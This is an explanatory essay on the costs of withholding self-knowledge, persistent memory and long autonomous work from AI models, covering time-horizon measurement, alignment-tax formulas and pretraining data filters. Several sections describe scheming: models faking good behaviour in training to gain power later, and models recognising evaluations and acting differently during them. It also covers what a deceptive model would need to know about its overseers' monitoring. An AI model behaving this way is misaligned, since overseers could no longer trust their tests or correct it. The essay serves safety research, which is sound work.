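# What it costs to withhold self-knowledge, memory and long autonomous work from AI models

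## Three abilities a developer could withhold, and why

AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude learn from data to produce text, write programs and operate other software. Their developers decide what information and abilities they get, both when building them and when selling them. Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, propose that developers temporarily withhold one or more of three abilities: knowledge of the model's own situation, memory between sessions, and the capacity to work alone for long periods. Any of the three could make a model with the wrong aims harder to correct. Customers also pay for all three, so withholding them would cost developers revenue.

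### From raw text to a working product

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model receives an enormous amount of text and repeatedly predicts the next piece. After each prediction, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve later predictions. The model gains general knowledge this way, including knowledge of what people have written about AI.

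Further training, or post-training, turns this predictor into something useful. The developer shows the model examples of good answers and then has it attempt tasks. People, other models or automatic checks score each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights towards behaviour that earns a higher score, called the reward. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when models are used, and less from making models larger. The report also puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A choice made in pretraining is therefore expensive to reverse, although later training can put back some of what the developer left out.

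In deployment the weights usually stay fixed, and everything particular to a job arrives as text: the developer's instructions, a description of the available tools, the user's documents and the conversation so far. All of this must fit in the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. A new session starts with the same weights and an empty window, unless other software has kept a record. A model becomes an agent when it is given tools for taking actions, such as a code runner or a browser.

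### The three abilities

Self-knowledge is what a model knows about being an AI and about its training, overseers, tools, surroundings and limits. Suppose a user asks an AI office assistant to move a meeting and tell the guests. An assistant that knows it can edit the calendar but cannot send email will move the meeting and ask the user to email the guests. Without that knowledge, it may say it has emailed them when it hasn't. Researchers call a model situationally aware when it can use its self-knowledge to decide what to do.

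Persistent memory is information that software saves from earlier sessions and places in the model's context window in later ones. With it, someone renovating a kitchen can return after a week and ask about the tiles without explaining the budget and floor plan again. This doesn't require changing the model itself.

The third ability is long autonomous work, in which an agent takes many steps without anyone approving them. For example, a programmer describes a bug in the evening, and the agent reads the code, tries a fix, runs the tests, studies the errors and tries again until it has a working version by morning.

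People measure this last ability in two ways that are easy to mix up. Running time is how long an agent works before it stops or a person steps in. Time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The evaluation organisation METR estimates it by giving agents over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fitting a curve that relates the chance of success to the time human experts took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the task length at which the curve crosses 50% measures difficulty, and that agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

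A model's measured time horizon can differ greatly from how long it works without interruption in practice. METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (METR, 2026). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median uninterrupted stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand exceeded roughly 42 minutes. Time horizons are even harder to estimate for newer models. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the capabilities it covers are getting harder to measure.

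The difference matters for anyone drafting a restriction. Stopping every agent after an hour limits running time, but a fast agent may finish several hours of a skilled person's work before then. An agent with a time horizon of an hour could also spend all night on a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, because METR counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### Why anyone would withhold them

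The worry behind the proposal has its fullest statement in Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*. Carlsmith uses "scheming" for a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. A job candidate who feigns enthusiasm to get through the interview is doing something similar. Such a model would pass tests of its motives because it understood what the tests were for. Carlsmith lists three requirements:

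1. Situational awareness: the model understands that it is a model in training, what the training will reward, and the basic nature of the world around it.
2. Beyond-episode goals: the model cares about what happens after the training episode is over.
3. A power-seeking strategy: the model believes that earning reward now will help it, or other AIs, to get power that serves those goals later.

Only part of a model's self-knowledge is relevant to the first requirement. A model can know that it has a calendar tool without knowing how its training assigns reward. Carlsmith expects models that do real-world tasks with live internet access to have situational awareness by default, because it helps with the tasks and the models can find the information.

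The second requirement depends on what counts as an episode. Carlsmith defines an episode as the span of time over which training actually pushes the model to care about results. If the reward depends only on whether a program passes its tests at the end of a task, the episode normally ends there. A model that sacrificed test results for some advantage next month would lose reward, so training would push against the goal that led it to do so. But a developer cannot make each task a separate episode just by labelling it one, because some training methods reward effects that carry over from one task into the next.

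Companies want agents that can work autonomously for long periods on aims such as making money over the coming year. Carlsmith thinks that training a model on long-term goals also makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode. This argument is about training, so a timer that stops a finished agent after an hour doesn't address it. The timer limits the damage the agent could do unattended, but doesn't change the goals it already has.

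Memory is not on the list, and its connection to scheming is an inference. It bears mainly on the third requirement, because a plan to gain power has to last until there is an opportunity. Stored notes could carry a plan, or an observation about how the monitoring works, from one session to the next. They could also restore self-knowledge that the developer had tried to keep out. But a model's lasting goals are stored in its weights, which are the same at the start of every session, so a scheming model without memory might reach the same conclusion each time. As a precaution against scheming, withholding memory looks less justified than withholding knowledge of training or keeping training tasks short.

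Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware model somewhat above human level, trained by standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks, and describes the number as a gut judgement. The probability might be lower because training could keep changing the model's goals even while it played along to protect them, which would defeat the purpose. The extra reasoning that scheming takes might also reduce the model's reward. But a model that cares only about its reward within the episode can also fake good behaviour, especially when the episode is long, so shorter training tasks could help even if full scheming never appears.

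The argument for *delaying* an ability rather than banning it is that some goals are easier to train away before the model has that ability. Before a model understands its training, a goal that extends beyond the episode tends to show in the model's behaviour. It sometimes leads the model to give up reward, and training penalises it. Developers can speed this up with adversarial training, building situations meant to tempt the model to act on such a goal. Once the model understands its training, the same goal gives it a reason to behave perfectly. Carlsmith therefore names adversarial training before situational awareness, and training on shorter tasks, as fairly simple ways to reduce the risk.

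Carlsmith acknowledges a weakness in the plan, which is that developers have difficulty telling when a model has become situationally aware, and the model may become aware before it develops the dangerous goal. In that case, the period when developers could safely correct the model would end before there was a dangerous goal to correct.

### Models that recognise a test

One part of the worry is no longer theoretical. O'Brien points out in *Evaluation Awareness* that the large developers base decisions about release and safeguards partly on tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than it would elsewhere. O'Brien cites British government testing in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. *Evaluation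 Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

A model can learn this without anyone teaching it on purpose. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) traced a rise in such remarks by the company's o3 model to a phase of training that was aimed purely at capability and included no alignment tests. Earlier work had found that the awareness changed how often o3 misbehaved.

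The size and even the direction of the effect vary. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests that runs from chat to robot control, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. These are different episodes, and the suspicion may have arisen in scenarios where the danger was easier to spot. In one episode where it suspected a test, the model wrote that refusing might be the correct response, but guessed that the testers wanted the liquid poured, and poured it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, treats awareness of tests as several abilities, so a developer who wanted to withhold it would first have to specify which kind.

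### What a restriction can look like

A restriction here means a developer's deliberate decision not to give a model an ability or information it could have had. A model that fails at long tasks because nobody knows how to train it for them is not restricted in this sense. Developers can impose a restriction in training, by shaping the model's weights, or in deployment, by controlling what the surrounding software gives the model and lets it do. They can remove an ability completely or only limit it. The entries below are examples.

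| Ability | Removal in training | Removal in deployment | Partial limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | Filter texts about AI out of the pretraining data | Leave facts about the model and its monitoring out of the instructions | Describe the model's tools to it, but not the methods of its overseers |
| Persistent memory | Never train the model to write or use notes for later sessions | Delete all notes when a session ends | Keep notes for one project, where the user can read and erase them |
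| Long autonomous work | Train on short tasks only | Require a person's approval for every step | Let the agent run for an hour, then ask a person whether it may go on |

A deployment restriction is usually a setting. The developer can lift it for one customer, tighten it after an incident or drop it next month, so mistakes are easy to fix, but a sales team can also quickly persuade the developer to remove it. Restrictions in training are harder to reverse and harder to limit to particular uses. A model that has never read about AI lacks that knowledge in every job it does, including jobs where it would have been harmless and useful.

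A limit applied only in training or only in deployment can also be incomplete. An agent with a browser can look up what a filter removed from its training data, and an agent that learned to work through long tasks in training still has the skill when a timer cuts it off. A partial limit may therefore protect less than it appears to, though it may also protect nearly as much as full removal while leaving most of the product intact. Developers have to find out which is true case by case.

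The proposal is to withhold one ability for a limited period and use that time for alignment work that is easier or safer while the model lacks it. Alignment researchers call the resulting losses an alignment tax. Users would bear some of it, through an assistant that forgets the kitchen or a repair that is not ready by morning. The developer would lose some sales, and if those customers moved to a rival without the restriction, the risk would move with them. The delay could even hinder alignment research, since the researchers use these models themselves. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about this, and thinks much of the useful research may not require a model with long-term goals.

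## How to put a price on a restriction

An alignment tax is the usefulness, money or time a developer gives up to make an AI system aligned. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and its popularity to Paul Christiano, both early writers on AI alignment. Yudkowsky's version, in a 2017 piece listed by EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, concerned added development time. In *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), Christiano used the phrase more broadly, for whatever is lost by insisting on aligned systems. According to EA Forum, he distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax. Developers can accept it, with or without persuasion, or researchers can reduce it by improving the methods.

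Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, measured one such tax at Anthropic. They wrote 14 imaginary conversations with a helpful assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and placed them ahead of each request. They then compared how well models wrote short Python functions with and without the added text. Small models did worse with it, presumably because it confused them, while large ones did about equally well. A tax measured on a small or old model may therefore not apply to a new one.

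Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, divided competitiveness into performance, cost and date. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from inside OpenAI, divides the tax in much the same way, into lower quality, extra spending on development, and later release. It gives a rough guess that developing InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it started from. The alignment work took about nine months for GPT-3, and later about three, because the team could reuse code and data. Adding lost customers as a fourth category would count the same loss twice, because customers leave when a product is worse, more expensive or late.

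The essay also suggests expressing lower quality in money by counting the cost of the extra computing needed to bring the safer model back up to the old standard. If the safer model always has to make two attempts and keep the better one, its running cost doubles, a tax of 100%. This works only where extra computing can make up the difference. An assistant without memory can't recover what a customer said last week by making more attempts.

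### A working formula

For the drop in quality, a rough formula will do:

**loss = share of use affected × value lost per affected use × (1 − share recovered by substitutes)**

The share of use that the restriction affects should be weighted by what each use is worth to customers, so that the loss is a share of the product's total value to them before the restriction. A substitute is another way to get what the restriction took away, such as pasting in old notes or splitting a long job into short ones. The effort of using a substitute must be subtracted from the share it recovers. If pasting in notes saves an hour of explaining but takes ten minutes, it recovers fifty minutes.

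Suppose a developer makes its coding agent stop after an hour and hand over whatever it has finished. The numbers here are invented. Jobs that need more than an hour make up 20% of the agent's value to customers. Each loses half its value because someone has to finish it by hand. Some customers learn to split a job into hour-long pieces and pass the agent's notes from one piece to the next, which recovers 40% of the lost value. The remaining loss is 0.20 × 0.50 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.06, or 6% of the agent's value to customers.

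| Share recovered by substitutes (invented) | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 40% | 6% |
| 80% | 2% |
| 90% | 1% |

Every ten percentage points of recovery reduce the loss by one point, but that point is a larger share of the remaining loss when recovery is already high. Going from 80% to 90% recovery halves the loss, from two points to one. A developer who wants to keep the one-hour limit might therefore do better to build a good tool for splitting jobs than to raise the limit to two hours.

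The loss can also be negative. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* reports that people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, so in that case the safer design was also more useful. A restriction could also make an assistant more useful if, for example, removing its memory stopped it from repeating an old mistake.

The formula leaves out the cost of building the restriction and of any delay to the release. A 6% loss of value to customers also doesn't necessarily mean 6% less revenue. According to the essay, even a 10% tax could drive away many customers in the long run if several companies sell similar models and switching is easy.

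### Where the numbers can come from

In an ablation, researchers remove one component of a system and measure how much worse it performs. This is the best source for the value lost per affected use because researchers can hold everything else constant, though that takes some care. When METR (2026) moved its tests to different software and kept the tasks the same, GPT-4o's estimated time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Much of this could be chance, although the drop in GPT-4o's average score was statistically significant. Differences of that size could easily hide the loss from a mild restriction. Ablations also miss how customers would respond to a restriction, for example by keeping their own notes if an agent's were deleted.

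Usage records are better for measuring the share of use that a restriction would affect. A developer can count how many sessions draw on saved notes, or how many jobs last longer than an hour. The records don't show what a job was worth, or how the customer would have managed without the feature. They also leave out jobs that customers never tried because the product couldn't do them, so records from a product without memory contain almost no sign of demand for memory.

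When a company adds or removes a feature, customers' behaviour reflects the whole loss, taking into account any substitutes they find, but it is hard to know what caused that behaviour. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safety measures that hindered some legitimate uses, and its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which had fewer such measures, gained more users. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives this as an example of an alignment tax but calls it only a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways. A company could get better evidence by withholding a feature from a random group of customers and comparing what the two groups use and buy. Even then, a trial of a few weeks might end before customers had learned to work around the missing feature, or before their contracts let them leave.

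### From a loss to months of delay

A percentage is hard to compare with a developer's lead over its rivals, which people usually state in months. We can convert the percentage to months by finding the older unrestricted model that serves customers as well as the new restricted one and counting the months between the two.

If the restriction shortens a model's time horizon, the trend in time horizons gives a short cut. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out, METR's original curve for each model has this form:

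log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the time a task takes a skilled person, p is the model's chance of success, and α and β are numbers fitted to the model's results. The right-hand side equals zero at the 50% time horizon. The 50% is an average over tasks with different success rates. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of about that length and always failed on another third.

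If horizons double every d months, a restriction that leaves a model with a fraction c of its horizon sets it back by d × log₂(1/c) months. Cutting the horizon to half sets the model back d months, and cutting it to a quarter sets it back 2d months. If the limit stays fixed while unrestricted models improve, the delay grows by a month every month. After m months, a model held at half of the original horizon is d + m months behind.

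In March 2025, METR first estimated that AI models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it retested 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 (confidence interval 107 to 161 days) and 89 days for those released since 2024. METR updated its chart again in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The table applies both January doubling times to a cap that is set at half of today's horizon and never raised.

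| Time since the cap began | Delay if horizons double every 131 days | Share of the unrestricted horizon left | Delay if horizons double every 89 days | Share of the unrestricted horizon left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 months | 50% | 2.9 months | 50% |
| 6 months | 10.3 months | 19% | 8.9 months | 12% |
| 12 months | 16.3 months | 7% | 14.9 months | 3% |

When progress is faster, the delay is shorter, but the restricted model can do a smaller share of what its rivals can. Which column matters more depends on whether customers care about being a few months behind or about the tasks they can't get done.

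The doubling time is better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a separate set of machine-learning tasks, finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's, but puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, compared with METR's estimate of about 12. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval for METR's estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours. A developer can therefore estimate with some confidence how many months of progress it would lose by halving the horizon, but would struggle to enforce a rule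 that no model may exceed a horizon of, say, ten hours.

Halving a horizon doesn't always remove the same amount of ability, however. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Cutting a ten-hour horizon to five hours is therefore a more serious restriction than cutting a twenty-minute horizon to ten, which may hardly matter.

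A larger doubt is whether the trend describes real work at all. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, Naam puts the best models' benchmark horizon on September 1 at 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which is therefore about 12 minutes. The benchmark figure was reconstructed from another index, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts. If so, d is larger for real work, and a cap at half the horizon causes a longer initial delay than the table shows.

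### Errors that distort the price

Using long jobs' share of all jobs instead of their share of value can badly understate the loss from a time limit. In the invented example, jobs of more than an hour accounted for 20% of the agent's value. If they were only 2% of its jobs, putting 2% into the formula would give a loss of 0.6%, a tenth of the right answer. This mistake is easy to make with real usage records. Most uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code are so short that a one-hour limit would leave nearly all of them untouched, but the few it interrupted might be the ones customers valued most.

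A benchmark may not reveal the loss of an ability that its tasks don't require. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, and points out that most real work draws on earlier conversations or familiarity with a project. Taking away an agent's memory of past sessions would probably make little difference to its score on METR's tasks, however useful memory is in an office. Very easy and very hard tests can also hide a loss. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, and when a model passes almost everything, a somewhat weaker one may too. At the other extreme, Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful, so no restriction could have lowered the score.

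**Adding up restrictions that interact.** Suppose the one-hour limit alone costs 6%, and deleting all notes at the end of each session alone costs 4%. Together they may cost more than 10%, because customers were getting round the limit by carrying notes from one session to the next. If splitting jobs recovers only 10% of the lost value without the notes, the loss from the limit rises to 9% and the total to 13%. Notes matter in work such as debugging a complex system, METR's example of a truly long task, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Adding the separate losses can also overstate the total, because a job that the limit has already made worthless loses nothing more when the notes are deleted. It is safest to test restrictions in the combination customers will face.

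Treating today's cost as permanent is a mistake. Some costs fall, as the time needed for alignment training did at OpenAI, and substitutes can improve. The cost of a fixed cap rises, and it may rise faster than the current trend implies. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) summarises a METR assessment from November, which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times). That comparison used a general capability index, not time horizons. If horizons sped up to match, doubling every 65 days instead of every 131, a model under the fixed cap would have 7% of the unrestricted horizon after six months, instead of 19%.

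## Withholding what a model knows about AI, its training and its overseers

Much of what a model knows about AI comes from news stories, research papers, science fiction and forum arguments about how to catch a deceptive machine. The most thorough way to withhold that knowledge is to leave such text out of pretraining. Millidge (2023) argued that developers should do this in *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* (ML is machine learning), and he expected almost no loss of general ability. Later experiments mostly support that prediction, but they didn't test tasks that depend on the missing knowledge.

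### The case for an ignorant model

According to Millidge, a model that fakes good behaviour in training must know that it is an AI in training, how training changes it, and probably something about its own design. It must expect to be deployed later with fewer constraints, and be able to recognise when that has happened. It also needs to know what its overseers reward and watch for and, if they inspect its internal workings for signs of deception, roughly how that inspection works. Millidge thought that a misaligned model gets only one attempt, and that without most of this knowledge it would be unlikely to fool even moderately competent overseers.

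Millidge proposed removing documents about how models work internally and about the methods researchers use to align them or catch misaligned ones. The crude version drops two websites where alignment researchers publish, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, along with the machine-learning papers on the main preprint server. Millidge guessed that this would remove about 80% of the relevant material. One reader thought removing whole sites was too crude and suggested using a language model to find documents on narrow topics, such as how developers will test AIs for deception. Millidge agreed that the filter could be much more selective.

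His reason for expecting a low cost was that these sources make up a tiny part of a training set of trillions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. He answered four objections:

1. *Models need this material to help with alignment research.* Millidge would train a model without it, test whether the model is safe, and only then teach it alignment research under close watch. He would keep the most sensitive details, such as exact test procedures, even from that model.
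2. *Machine-learning papers may improve reasoning in general, as computer code seems to.* He would be surprised if removing the alignment forums alone had this effect, because they hold so little text, but he didn't extend that to the machine-learning papers. If there was a loss, he would accept it.
3. *Good training text is running out.* The amount at stake is small, and developers already discard good text for other reasons, such as copyright.
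4. *Some material will slip through, and a clever model will work out the rest.* He granted that this might happen, but thought it very unlikely that the filter would have no effect.

The fourth objection is the strongest. *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, a page from the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that any AI smart enough to be dangerous can work out for itself that resources are useful, whether or not its training data says so. That is plausible for general truths, but less so for the details of how one company monitors its models, which nobody could work out by reasoning alone.

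But a model has sources other than published text. Later training can make it more alert to tests, as it did with OpenAI's o3. A model can also infer some items on Millidge's list from its situation, such as whether a given conversation is a test, and no filter can delete the clues in the conversation itself.

### Taking out the text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closest to trying Millidge's idea. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), and varied only the text about AI. Their filter used lists of terms to find general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining documents and 7.88% of those in a later stage that used higher-quality text. They replaced the flagged documents by repeating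 others, so every model trained on the same amount of text.

The researchers measured behaviour with 4,174 questions that each described a situation and offered an AI two possible actions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbooks about AI safety. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action after pretraining alone. The last column is their average score on seven standard tests after post-training.

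| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions | Average on seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 0.49 |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 0.48 |
| Text about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 0.45 |

The fall from 0.49 to 0.48 is very small and could be chance, because the researchers trained each version only once. Scores for general knowledge and arithmetic didn't change. The largest fall, from 0.33 to 0.28, was on a test of handling individual letters in words. These results support Millidge's expectation that filtering would do little harm, especially since the filter removed far more text than the tiny part he had in mind. A developer that already uses all the good text it can find might lose more, because it would have to repeat documents to replace the filtered text.

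However, the average is weak evidence of how much ability a model loses by knowing less about AI. None of the seven tests involves debugging a training run or designing a machine-learning experiment, so a model could lose those skills entirely and keep its score. The filter also left basic knowledge of AI in place, so Tice and colleagues didn't test a model that doesn't know what it is. Their questions measured which action a model would choose, not what it understood about its training.

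### Why adding text weakens the case

The model in the last row of the table was trained on the same text as the unfiltered model, plus invented documents in which AIs face high-stakes decisions and choose well. These documents made up about 1% of its training text. Its rate of misaligned choices fell to 9%, a much larger improvement than the filter achieved. Its rate was 6% on the textbook questions, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, which suggests that it hadn't just memorised answers. After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

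A developer can improve a model's behaviour more by adding text than by removing it, and the model keeps its knowledge of AI. Doing both worked about as well as adding text alone. When the researchers added the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout. A developer could therefore use this method on a model it already has, whereas filtering requires a new pretraining run. Adding the documents lowered average test scores by two to four percentage points, more than filtering did. O'Brien, who worked on both this study and an earlier one on weapons knowledge, later described the benefit of filtering as modest and said the team had not made it a central recommendation.

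Filtering may hinder later training. A fourth model, trained on extra documents about *misaligned* AIs, made more misaligned choices than the unfiltered model before post-training (51% on the article questions) but fewer afterwards, possibly because post-training can more easily suppress behaviour that a model has already learned to recognise.

None of this settles Millidge's question, because he wanted to deprive a deceptive model of the knowledge it needs, and documents about AIs making high-stakes decisions give a model more of it. A scheming model that knew the expected answer would also choose it, so a low rate of misaligned choices can't rule out scheming. The models in the study were probably too weak to use this strategy, but a much larger model might be able to.

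Choosing between two written options is also very different from using tools to complete a task with many steps, which these models couldn't do. The largest commercial models are orders of magnitude bigger, and their post-training includes methods the study left out, such as reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effects could be larger or smaller under those conditions.

Tice and colleagues still see a use for narrow filters. For example, detailed discussions of how overseers monitor a model's written reasoning could help the model infer when someone is reading that reasoning. In 2025, O'Brien planned to filter out discussion of evaluation and oversight methods and see how a model's behaviour changed. He has since pointed out that, without filtering, future models will learn from detailed post-mortems of AI incidents, and that it is unclear how much this would help a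 misaligned model. A narrow filter would remove much less that customers use than one that removes discussion of AI in general. It is also closer to Millidge's purpose, and the experiment with the broad filter provides little evidence of how well a narrow one would work.

### How filters work and what they cost

The best measurements of pretraining filters come from studies of medical or weapons knowledge. They show the downsides of removing a subject from a model, but they apply to knowledge about AI only by analogy.

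A document filter keeps or discards each document as a whole. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used one to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. A program first searched every document for terms from a list, which takes little compute. Documents with two or more of the terms, 8.42% of the pretraining set, could then go to a small language model that classified their content. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this second step and discarded all of those documents. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models did little better than guessing on some tests of the unwanted knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. EleutherAI's shorter account of the work, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, mentions a slight fall in general knowledge under the strictest version.

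The filter took less than 1% of the computation used in training, but a larger share of chip time. It occupied 80 high-end chips for about a day and a half, or some 2,900 chip-hours, including time when the chips sat idle during the word search. Tice and colleagues give about 20,000 chip-hours for training a model of the same size on the same amount of text, so filtering used about 14% as much chip time as training. The share would be smaller for a much larger model, because the work of filtering depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model.

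Token filters judge each token separately, so they don't throw away a whole news article because of one paragraph, as a document filter does. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine from a model while keeping biology. A small model used the words on both sides of each token to label it as medical or not, since "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing. The researchers then either left the medical tokens in the text but stopped the main model from learning to predict them, or replaced them with a blank marker.

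With the blank marker, the largest token-filtered model (1.8 billion parameters) was so poor at medical text that an unfiltered model could match it using one seven-thousandth of the training computation. Matching a document-filtered model took about one thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than normal in biology, but did no worse in subjects less related to medicine. Both kinds of filter were more effective on larger models.

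Token filters look well suited to removing knowledge about AI, because people mention AI in passing in all sorts of documents. But filtering out medicine also caused a small loss in biology, and a poor filter for AI could similarly weaken a model's statistics and programming, which share methods with machine learning. That loss would matter far more, because programming is one of the main things customers pay for.

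Mistakes in filtering are also easy to make and slow to discover. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study done for Anthropic, compared several ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that did best on the test documents didn't help when the researchers added it as a second check on real training data, and the resulting models had slightly more knowledge about weapons than unfiltered ones. The best filter lowered accuracy on questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. That removed only a third of the margin over guessing, with no significant loss on the other tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments of this kind as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. A developer may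 have to pay for a whole pretraining run before learning what a filter has removed.

The weapons studies also suggest a difficulty for Millidge's plan to teach a safe model alignment research later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained their filtered models on 300 million tokens of the missing biology, and the models still had less knowledge of it than the unfiltered one. This is a success when the aim is to stop people from restoring dangerous knowledge, but it also means that brief extra training may not bring a model to the level of an unrestricted one if a developer later wants to lift the restriction. Longer training could still be affordable, because 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of what those models were originally trained on.

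Millidge also suggested that, if removing the text proved too costly, developers might train models on plausible but subtly wrong texts about alignment. The biology researchers tried something similar with false documents written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The documents gave no clear benefit beyond filtering, and often raised the filtered models' scores on tests of the knowledge they were meant to suppress.

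The analogy is weakest on whether a filter would keep working. Training a model as an office assistant doesn't usually teach it virology, but it does expose the model to its own tools, instructions and tests. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out papers that describe how AIs could scheme or sabotage, but only as future work.

### Who would miss the knowledge

Machine-learning engineers would be the first to notice if a model withheld what it knows about AI. They use models to prepare data, find faults in training code and make it run faster. Some work far outside the AI companies. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) describes a small travel app whose developer trained its search and ranking models himself, and points out that techniques once confined to AI laboratories are now part of ordinary software development.

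The reaction to a limit on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gives some evidence of what this knowledge is worth. When Anthropic released the model in June 2026, it limited the help Fable would give with developing leading language models, such as designing chips or the systems that spread training over many computers. The limit applied in deployment, and the knowledge was still in the weights. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The reaction was far out of proportion to those numbers. Much of the anger was about secrecy, because at first users couldn't tell when the limit applied. Fortune (2026) reported that within days Anthropic agreed to tell users when it passed their requests to a weaker model. But researchers also objected to losing the best available model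 for their work.

The 0.03% figure is the wrong input for estimating the loss from a pretraining filter, because it measures traffic rather than value and covers only a narrow set of tasks. Used in the formula for the loss from a restriction, it would give at most 0.03%, even if every affected request became worthless. As an invented example, if machine-learning work of every kind made up 4% of a product's value, a filter halved the value of that work, and substitutes recovered a quarter of the loss, the remaining loss would be 0.04 × 0.50 × 0.75 = 1.5%, fifty times as much. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much machine-learning work outside the leading laboratories the filter affects.

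The developer itself may lose the most. Anthropic justified the limits on Fable partly on the grounds that recent models can speed up their own development. A developer whose models knew no machine learning would lose that help. If models made its research 1.5 times as fast, for example, work that takes four months with them would take six without them. The developer could keep an unfiltered version for its own staff, but that version would carry the risk the filter was meant to remove.

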